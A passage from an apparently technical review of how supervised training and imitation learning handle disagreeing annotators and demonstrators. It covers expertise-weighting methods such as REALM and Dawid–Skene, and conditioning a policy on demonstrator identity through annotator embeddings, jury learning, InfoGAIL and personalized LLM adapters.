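The main objection to estimating expertise from agreement is that a competent minority can look the same as poor workers. Suppose a nurse and two novices answer the same ten first-aid questions and agree on six. On each of the other four, the nurse gives the right answer but both novices choose the same myth, such as tilting the head back to stop a nosebleed, so majority vote picks the myth.

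REALM's formula does no better on these labels alone. If the nurse is always right, each novice gives the right answer six times in ten. The best-fitting expertise score for each novice is then 0.47, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and each wrong one 0.133. Each novice therefore adds $-6\log 0.6-4\log 0.133=11.1$ to the loss. If the novices are always right instead, only the nurse adds 11.1, so the total loss is lower.

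| Assumption | Loss from the nurse | Loss from the novices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse is always right | 0 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| The novices are always right | 11.1 | 0 | 11.1 |

Training that minimises this loss would teach the model the myths and rate the nurse as a poor worker, because the novices made the same mistakes. If the novices had each made four mistakes, but on different questions from each other, the loss would be 22.2 assuming the nurse was right and 25.0 assuming either novice was right. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes an algorithm that finds experts by voting on groups of questions at once. Two people who guess among four options match on three questions only one time in 64, so repeated agreement is a sign of expertise, but people who believe the same myths also agree repeatedly.

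Ghiasvand and colleagues' own simulations show the problem when one annotator who is right 90% of the time is paired with others who are right 10% of the time. On OpenBookQA, which has four options, the poor annotators' mistakes were spread over three wrong answers, and REALM still scored 53.2% with nine of them in the pool. PIQA, a test of everyday physics, has two options, so all their mistakes landed on the same wrong answer. REALM's accuracy fell from 65.2% with two poor annotators to 43.6% with nine, which is worse than guessing. Dawid–Skene can fail with a smaller majority of poor annotators. With two on OpenBookQA, it led to 19.4% accuracy, compared with 44.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on every label.

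*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) lists extensions of Dawid–Skene that model groups of similar workers and correlated behaviour. But recognising that the two novices think alike doesn't settle the first-aid example. If we count them as one person, the two assumptions tie at 11.1 each, and we need information from outside the labels to break the tie.

The base model's knowledge is one source of information about which annotators are reliable. On PIQA with two poor annotators, REALM favored the reliable one even though favoring the poor ones would have given a lower loss. Flan-T5 probably had enough knowledge of physics for its answers to match the reliable annotator's from the start. The base model won't help in this way on subjects it has learned little about, or where it has learned the same myth as the poor annotators.

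Trainers can also check some answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a data set for testing audio-visual models, fixes the labels of a trusted subset and uses it to set each annotator's initial confusion matrix. It also starts with a strong assumption that its in-house experts are reliable. But a few checks may not be enough. In the first-aid example, even after a trainer confirms the nurse's answer on two of the disputed questions, the loss is still slightly lower if the novices are right about the other two (21.6 against 22.2). After a third check, the loss is lower if the nurse is right about the remaining question.

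One check can be enough under a different model of the mistakes. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that all demonstrators mix the same two kinds of behaviour, one good and one bad, in different proportions. Unlike the random errors in Beliaev and colleagues' model, the bad behaviour can follow a consistent pattern. Their method separates the two kinds by learning to predict which demonstrator produced each action, but an expert must judge at least one example to establish which kind is good. If each of the disputed first-aid answers comes from either current guidance or old myths, checking one answer settles all four.

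Trainers may instead know how reliable each demonstrator is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the trainer declares how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best behaviour, and the method rules out every goal that contradicts those limits. If we know that the nurse gets at most one question in ten wrong, she must be right on at least three of the four disputed questions, however many novices disagree. If the declared limit is wrong, this conclusion may be wrong too.

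None of this settles a disagreement about values. Suppose the ten writers answer many requests for advice with a single word, six always saying yes and four always saying no. A model that matches their split and treats everyone as an expert has a loss of 6.73 per request. A model that always says yes and treats the four who say no as random guessers has a loss of only $4\times 0.693=2.77$. REALM's formula therefore favours mode collapse relative to the pool, and it gives four people with a considered view an expertise score of zero. An answer key could raise their scores only if someone first decided who should leave their job.

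## When the differences are choices: conditioning on the demonstrator

REALM's formula gives four writers an expertise score of zero only because they say no. Another family of methods assumes instead that several behaviours are acceptable and that the policy needs an input to select among them. The policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,k)$, where $k$ stands for a demonstrator or a way of behaving.

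Suppose the training log marks each of the ten drivers with a 0 if they pass obstacles on the left and a 1 if they pass on the right. With the same demonstrations and the same squared-error loss, a policy that outputs one action now learns a separate average for each mark, −1 for drivers marked 0 and +1 for drivers marked 1. Both actions get the car past the obstacle, whereas the average over all ten drivers leads to a crash. The expected loss falls from 0.96 to zero.

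How much this helps depends on where the variation lies:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\mu(s)\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\mu(s,k)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert \mu(s,k)-\mu(s)\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu(s,k)$ is the average action of demonstrators with mark $k$. The first term on the right is the variation among people with the same mark, and the second is the variation between marks. For the ten drivers, all 0.96 is in the second term. If instead every driver went left six times in ten, even a separate mark for each driver would not help, because each driver's own average would be −0.2.

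Similarly, under log loss, knowing who the writer is can lower the expected loss by at most the information that identity carries about the answer. For the ten writers, that is the whole 0.673, because no writer ever changes their answer.

### When the data record who did what

The simplest method is to train a separate model for each person, as the flight simulator team did for its three pilots, but this leaves little data per model. If Ouyang and colleagues' roughly 13,000 demonstrations were split evenly among their 40 contractors, each model would have about 325. Most later methods therefore share one network and make only a small part of it specific to each person.

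Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, learned an embedding vector $e_i$ for each annotator. The network scales the vector by a weight and adds it to the representation of the text:

$$\alpha=(W_s e_s)^\top(W_a e_i)$$

Here $e_s$ represents the text, and $W_s$ and $W_a$ are learned matrices. Because the weight depends on both text and annotator, an annotator's vector can matter a lot for one text and hardly at all for another. The task was to predict the label a particular annotator gave. The table shows accuracy for BERT-base, first for annotators in the training data and then for new ones.

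| Data set | Labels per annotator | Known, text only | Known, with vector | New, text only | New, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 60 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Emotions | 2,361 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 133 | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Inference | 24 | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 41 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

The vectors helped most on sentiment, although those annotators had supplied only 41 labels each on average. Deng and colleagues also tried a second vector, which averages learned representations of the labels a person gave to other texts. It reflects how often someone chooses "very negative", for example, but not which texts they choose it for. On sentiment, this vector alone raised accuracy to 62.9%, and using both vectors raised it to 64.6%. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning how harshly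 each person rates in general rather than how they read a given text.

An ensemble can give each annotator their own classifier. In *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026) trained each member of an ensemble on only one annotator's labels, then learned how much weight to give each member. They compared this with an ensemble whose members trained on labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Both scores measure how well the combined prediction matched the split of people's labels, and lower is better.

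| Data set | Annotators | Log loss, random | Log loss, per annotator | Distance, random | Distance, per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic misogyny | 3 | 0.572 | 0.656 | 0.537 | 0.559 |
| Brexit hate speech | 6 | 0.344 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.237 |
| Abusive dialogue | 8 | 0.215 | 0.299 | 0.185 | 0.155 |
| Offensive tweets | 670 | 0.509 | 0.651 | 0.365 | 0.403 |

Ensembles with one member per annotator had higher log loss on every data set. They came closer to the annotators' real split, measured by distance, only on the two data sets with six and eight annotators. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so members with less data may have been overconfident. In the data set with 670 annotators, each person supplied only about 50 labels, too few to train a good classifier. The test measures only the members' combined prediction, so it doesn't show how well each member imitated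 its own annotator.

### Juries

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let whoever runs the model choose whose judgements count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. Their model combines a representation of the comment with learned vectors for the annotator and for the annotator's demographic groups, much as a film recommendation system predicts what each viewer will like. A moderator then uses it in three steps:

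1. The moderator fills twelve seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men.
2. The program draws matching annotators from the data, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the twelve ratings.
3. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

Because the program predicts each person's judgment rather than a group's, two jurors who fit the same description can disagree. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, so the moderator can see how much the result depends on who the jurors are.

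On comments the annotators had not rated in training, the jury model's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one prediction for everyone. The standard model's error was much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). The jury model nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators. Its error in predicting the average rating of ten people was also lower, at 0.27 against 0.41, even with the mix of raters unchanged.

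Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of jurors who weren't White was 2.9 times the share among the original raters. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The study shows that the choice of raters affects a substantial minority of decisions, but not that the new verdicts suited the moderators' communities better. A standard model's decisions also depend on who the raters are, and its raters are whoever happened to label its data.

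### When nobody recorded who did what

Without identities, a policy can still learn a hidden code, an input whose meaning it works out from the demonstrations. An early example is InfoGAIL, from Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*. The policy practises in a simulator with a code $c$, drawn at random and held fixed for a whole drive. Two other networks train alongside it. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an action came from the policy rather than a person, and $Q$ guesses the code from the driving. The objective is

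$$\min_{\pi,Q}\ \big[\,C(\pi)-\lambda_1 L_I(\pi,Q)-\lambda_2 H(\pi)\,\big]$$

Here $C$ measures how well the best discriminator can tell the policy's actions from people's:

$$C(\pi)=\max_D\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\log D+\mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}\log(1-D)\Big)$$

The first average runs over the policy's actions and the second over people's.

- The first term, $C$, sets up a contest. The discriminator gets better at telling the policy's actions from people's, and the policy gets better at passing its actions off as human.
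- The second term rewards driving that reveals the code. It is $L_I=\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\mid\tau)]+H(c)$, where $\tau$ is the drive and $H(c)$ is the entropy of the codes. With two equally likely codes, $L_I$ is 0.693 if $Q$ always guesses correctly and with certainty. If the policy ignores the code, $L_I$ can't rise above zero. It is never more than the information that the drive carries about the code.
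- The last term rewards randomness in the policy's actions. It made no difference in the driving tests, where the policy was a Gaussian of fixed width.

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last two terms count.

One test used 80 short recordings of a person passing another car on the left or the right in a racing simulator. The policy received camera images and one of two codes. By the end of training, one code almost always produced a pass on the left and the other a pass on the right. $Q$ assigned 81.9% of the moments in the human recordings to the correct side, compared with 50% for guessing and 90.8% for a network trained with the correct labels.

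Without the second term, the policy overtook on the right and then swung sharply left after passing. The discriminator judged one moment at a time, so this maneuver could look human at each moment even though no person had driven that way. Text that splices together two writers' answers has a similar problem.

InfoGAIL also requires the proportions of the codes in advance, and the test used equal proportions. For the ten drivers, two equally likely codes could not both separate the sides and match the pool's 60% left. If one code always meant left, the other would have to mean left 20% of the time. Five equally likely codes would work, with three for left and two for right, but an engineer would have to know the split to choose five.

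Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, reached much the same objective from a different starting point. They wanted a policy whose behavior varies widely when the code is unknown and hardly at all once the code is set. They also warn that a high or rising loss in the network that guesses the code probably means the policy is doing the same thing under every code.

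A code can also be learned from recorded demonstrations alone, without practice in a simulator. In *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019) trained one network to assign each whole demonstration to one of a few categories, and a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions given the situation and the category. They tested this on a simulated arm that could reach for any of four targets. Plain behavioural cloning reached a target in 33% of 400 attempts, and 98 of its 133 successes were at the same target. The researchers call this a near collapse to one mode, though averaging between demonstrations may also explain the many attempts that reached no target. With four categories, the policy succeeded 98% of the time, and each category sent the arm to a different target.

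These tasks had a few clearly separate modes. A code must carry enough information to distinguish the modes, according to Datres and colleagues' bound, but it need not represent a person, or even a choice. In the earlier example, where the ambulance was missing from the log, a hidden code could easily come to represent "ambulance behind" as if it were a driving style. Selecting that code on a quiet road would then make the car swerve for no reason.

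### New people

A policy that learned a vector for each of its demonstrators has no vector for anyone new. In Deng and colleagues' tests on new annotators, the vectors lowered accuracy on all five data sets, by about a point or less on four and by more on sentiment. A developer can avoid most of this loss by using the text-only model for new annotators, but those annotators then get none of the vectors' benefit.

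One possible solution is to describe people by traits such as age and gender, which a newcomer can state. This works only if the model learns how people with those traits tend to judge, rather than using the traits to identify individuals in the training data.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adding demographic groups improves a model that already learns from each annotator's labels. It used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 of the annotators in the data set used for jury learning. The basic model gave each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared network. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, and a third kept those layers but assigned annotators to groups at random. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

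| Annotators | No groups | True groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither education nor sexual orientation made a significant difference. But every version already had about 22 labels from each annotator, so traits could still be useful for someone who has given no labels.

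In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that case with Llama 3 8B on five data sets containing 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. They prefixed each text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with a number identifying the annotator, or with both. For people in the training data, traits improved predictions a little and the number improved them much more. Adding traits to the number made no real difference. For people outside the training data, traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. On sentiment, the largest data set, they trained the model on labels from 1,036 annotators and tested it on 297 new ones.

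The researchers then checked which known annotators the model predicted better when it was given their traits. The gains were largest for people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared, and there was no consistent gain for people with common profiles. The model had mostly used traits to identify individual annotators, which doesn't work when many people share a profile. In the sentiment data, for instance, 86 annotators were white women in their fifties with some college education.

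This is strong evidence that a demographic description often works by identifying individuals. It is weaker evidence that groups don't differ, because all the annotators were in the United States, the study covers only four traits, and one data set had 86 people to learn from. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which traits helped and ID numbers hurt.

The jury model's results had also seemed to support using group traits. With traits but no individual identities, its error was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard model. But Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) point out that the standard model predicted combined ratings rather than individual ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of traits. Adding individual identities lowered the error further, to 0.61.

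A few examples from the newcomer may be more useful than a demographic profile. Deng and colleagues' second vector, for example, depends only on which labels someone has given, so a developer could compute it from a handful of labels. In robotics, *Learning From Diverse Experts* describes each demonstrator by how much they value each of several shared criteria. A new demonstrator might then be represented as a new balance between, say, speed and comfort, and the paper reports that its method transfers to preferences absent from training.

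### Someone has to choose

A policy that takes $k$ as an input needs a value for $k$ before it can act. In an ordinary model, training determines how much each person influences the output, based on how much of the data they wrote. Conditioning postpones the choice of whom to imitate until people use the model.

The developer can pick one demonstrator for everybody. This is reasonable for a car if both sides are equally safe, and an engineer can switch to the other code when the left side is blocked. For advice, it gives every user one writer's opinion. This is mode collapse relative to the pool, although at least the developer chose it.

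The developer can also draw a demonstrator at random, which gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_k v_k\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s,k)$$

This is still mixing, but the developer now sets the weights $v_k$ after training. In the earlier case where the four writers who say no supplied two-thirds of the answers, an ordinary model mostly outputs "no". A conditioned model trained on the same data outputs "yes" 60% of the time if the developer weights all ten writers equally.

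A model that randomly picks a demonstrator to imitate has to keep the same one long enough to act consistently. A car that picked a new driver to imitate at every moment would steer left, then right, and could still hit the obstacle. An adviser that picks one writer per user will give the same opinion to a user who asks twice, but the user still gets that opinion by chance.

Letting users choose which writer the model imitates means the choice isn't left to chance, but a label like "writer 17" means nothing to them. Demographic labels would be easier to understand, but the evidence on traits suggests they could be misleading. Short samples of each writer's answers would be a better guide, though many users would probably still pick a writer who already agrees with them.

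For a question like whether to quit a job, it may be best to give users the case for each side rather than choose one. A conditioned model can do this by generating one answer as a writer who says yes and another as a writer who says no, even when each demonstration in the data argues for only one side.

### Free-form answers

Most of this evidence concerns labels or robot movements. The equivalent for SFT would be to put a code identifying the writer before each prompt and train on log loss as usual. A fine-tuned model already infers what kind of writer it is continuing from the opening words of the answer. The code would supply that information before the first word and let someone choose the kind of writer. Annotation-anchored training is similar, but its tags describe what an answer is about rather than who wrote it.

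Released SFT data sets seldom identify their writers, so researchers have mostly worked with text that people posted under their own accounts. *Personality Latents* (2026) represents each person by 128 numbers. A small adapter turns these into 24 vectors that go before the prompt to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose weights stay unchanged. The method also trains an encoder to predict a person's 128 numbers from up to 32 of their posts, so it can represent people who weren't in the training data if they have written something. Training took about 17 hours on one graphics card, but the training loss hadn't clearly converged.

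Other projects divide the shared and personal parts differently. *PLUME* (2026) gives each user a small set of personal parameters within a shared structure, so a model per person takes much less storage. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) trains a network to produce such parameters and tests it on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and the titles of scholarly articles. *CARD* (2026) shares most of the adaptation among clusters of similar users, then uses a small vector for each user to adjust the scores of candidate next words. Pooling within a cluster gives each adapter more data, though someone who writes unlike everyone else may gain little.

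*Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) represents a user partly by how their reviews differ from other people's reviews of similar items. This suits the aim of conditioning, because what the reviewers have in common can stay in the shared model. By contrast, *GRAVITY* (2025) includes a version that fine-tunes on readers' book reviews with a demographic description in the prompt. The results on traits give reason to doubt that such a description would generalize to new readers.

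These systems are meant to write as a particular user would, whereas an assistant trained on hired writers must answer someone else's question in one of several acceptable ways. *PRISM-X* (2026) is closer to the assistant's setting. It puts a learned vector for each user in front of the prompt and compares this with pooled training, but it learns from people's preferences between answers rather than from answers they wrote. No published study appears to have conditioned an assistant on which hired annotator wrote each demonstration.

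A developer that pays annotators could easily run that experiment because it already knows who wrote each answer. Storing an anonymous code with each answer would take almost no effort, and working out who wrote what later may be impossible. Publishing the codes carries some risk because they link all of one person's answers. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that a person's past writing can reveal sensitive traits through indirect clues.
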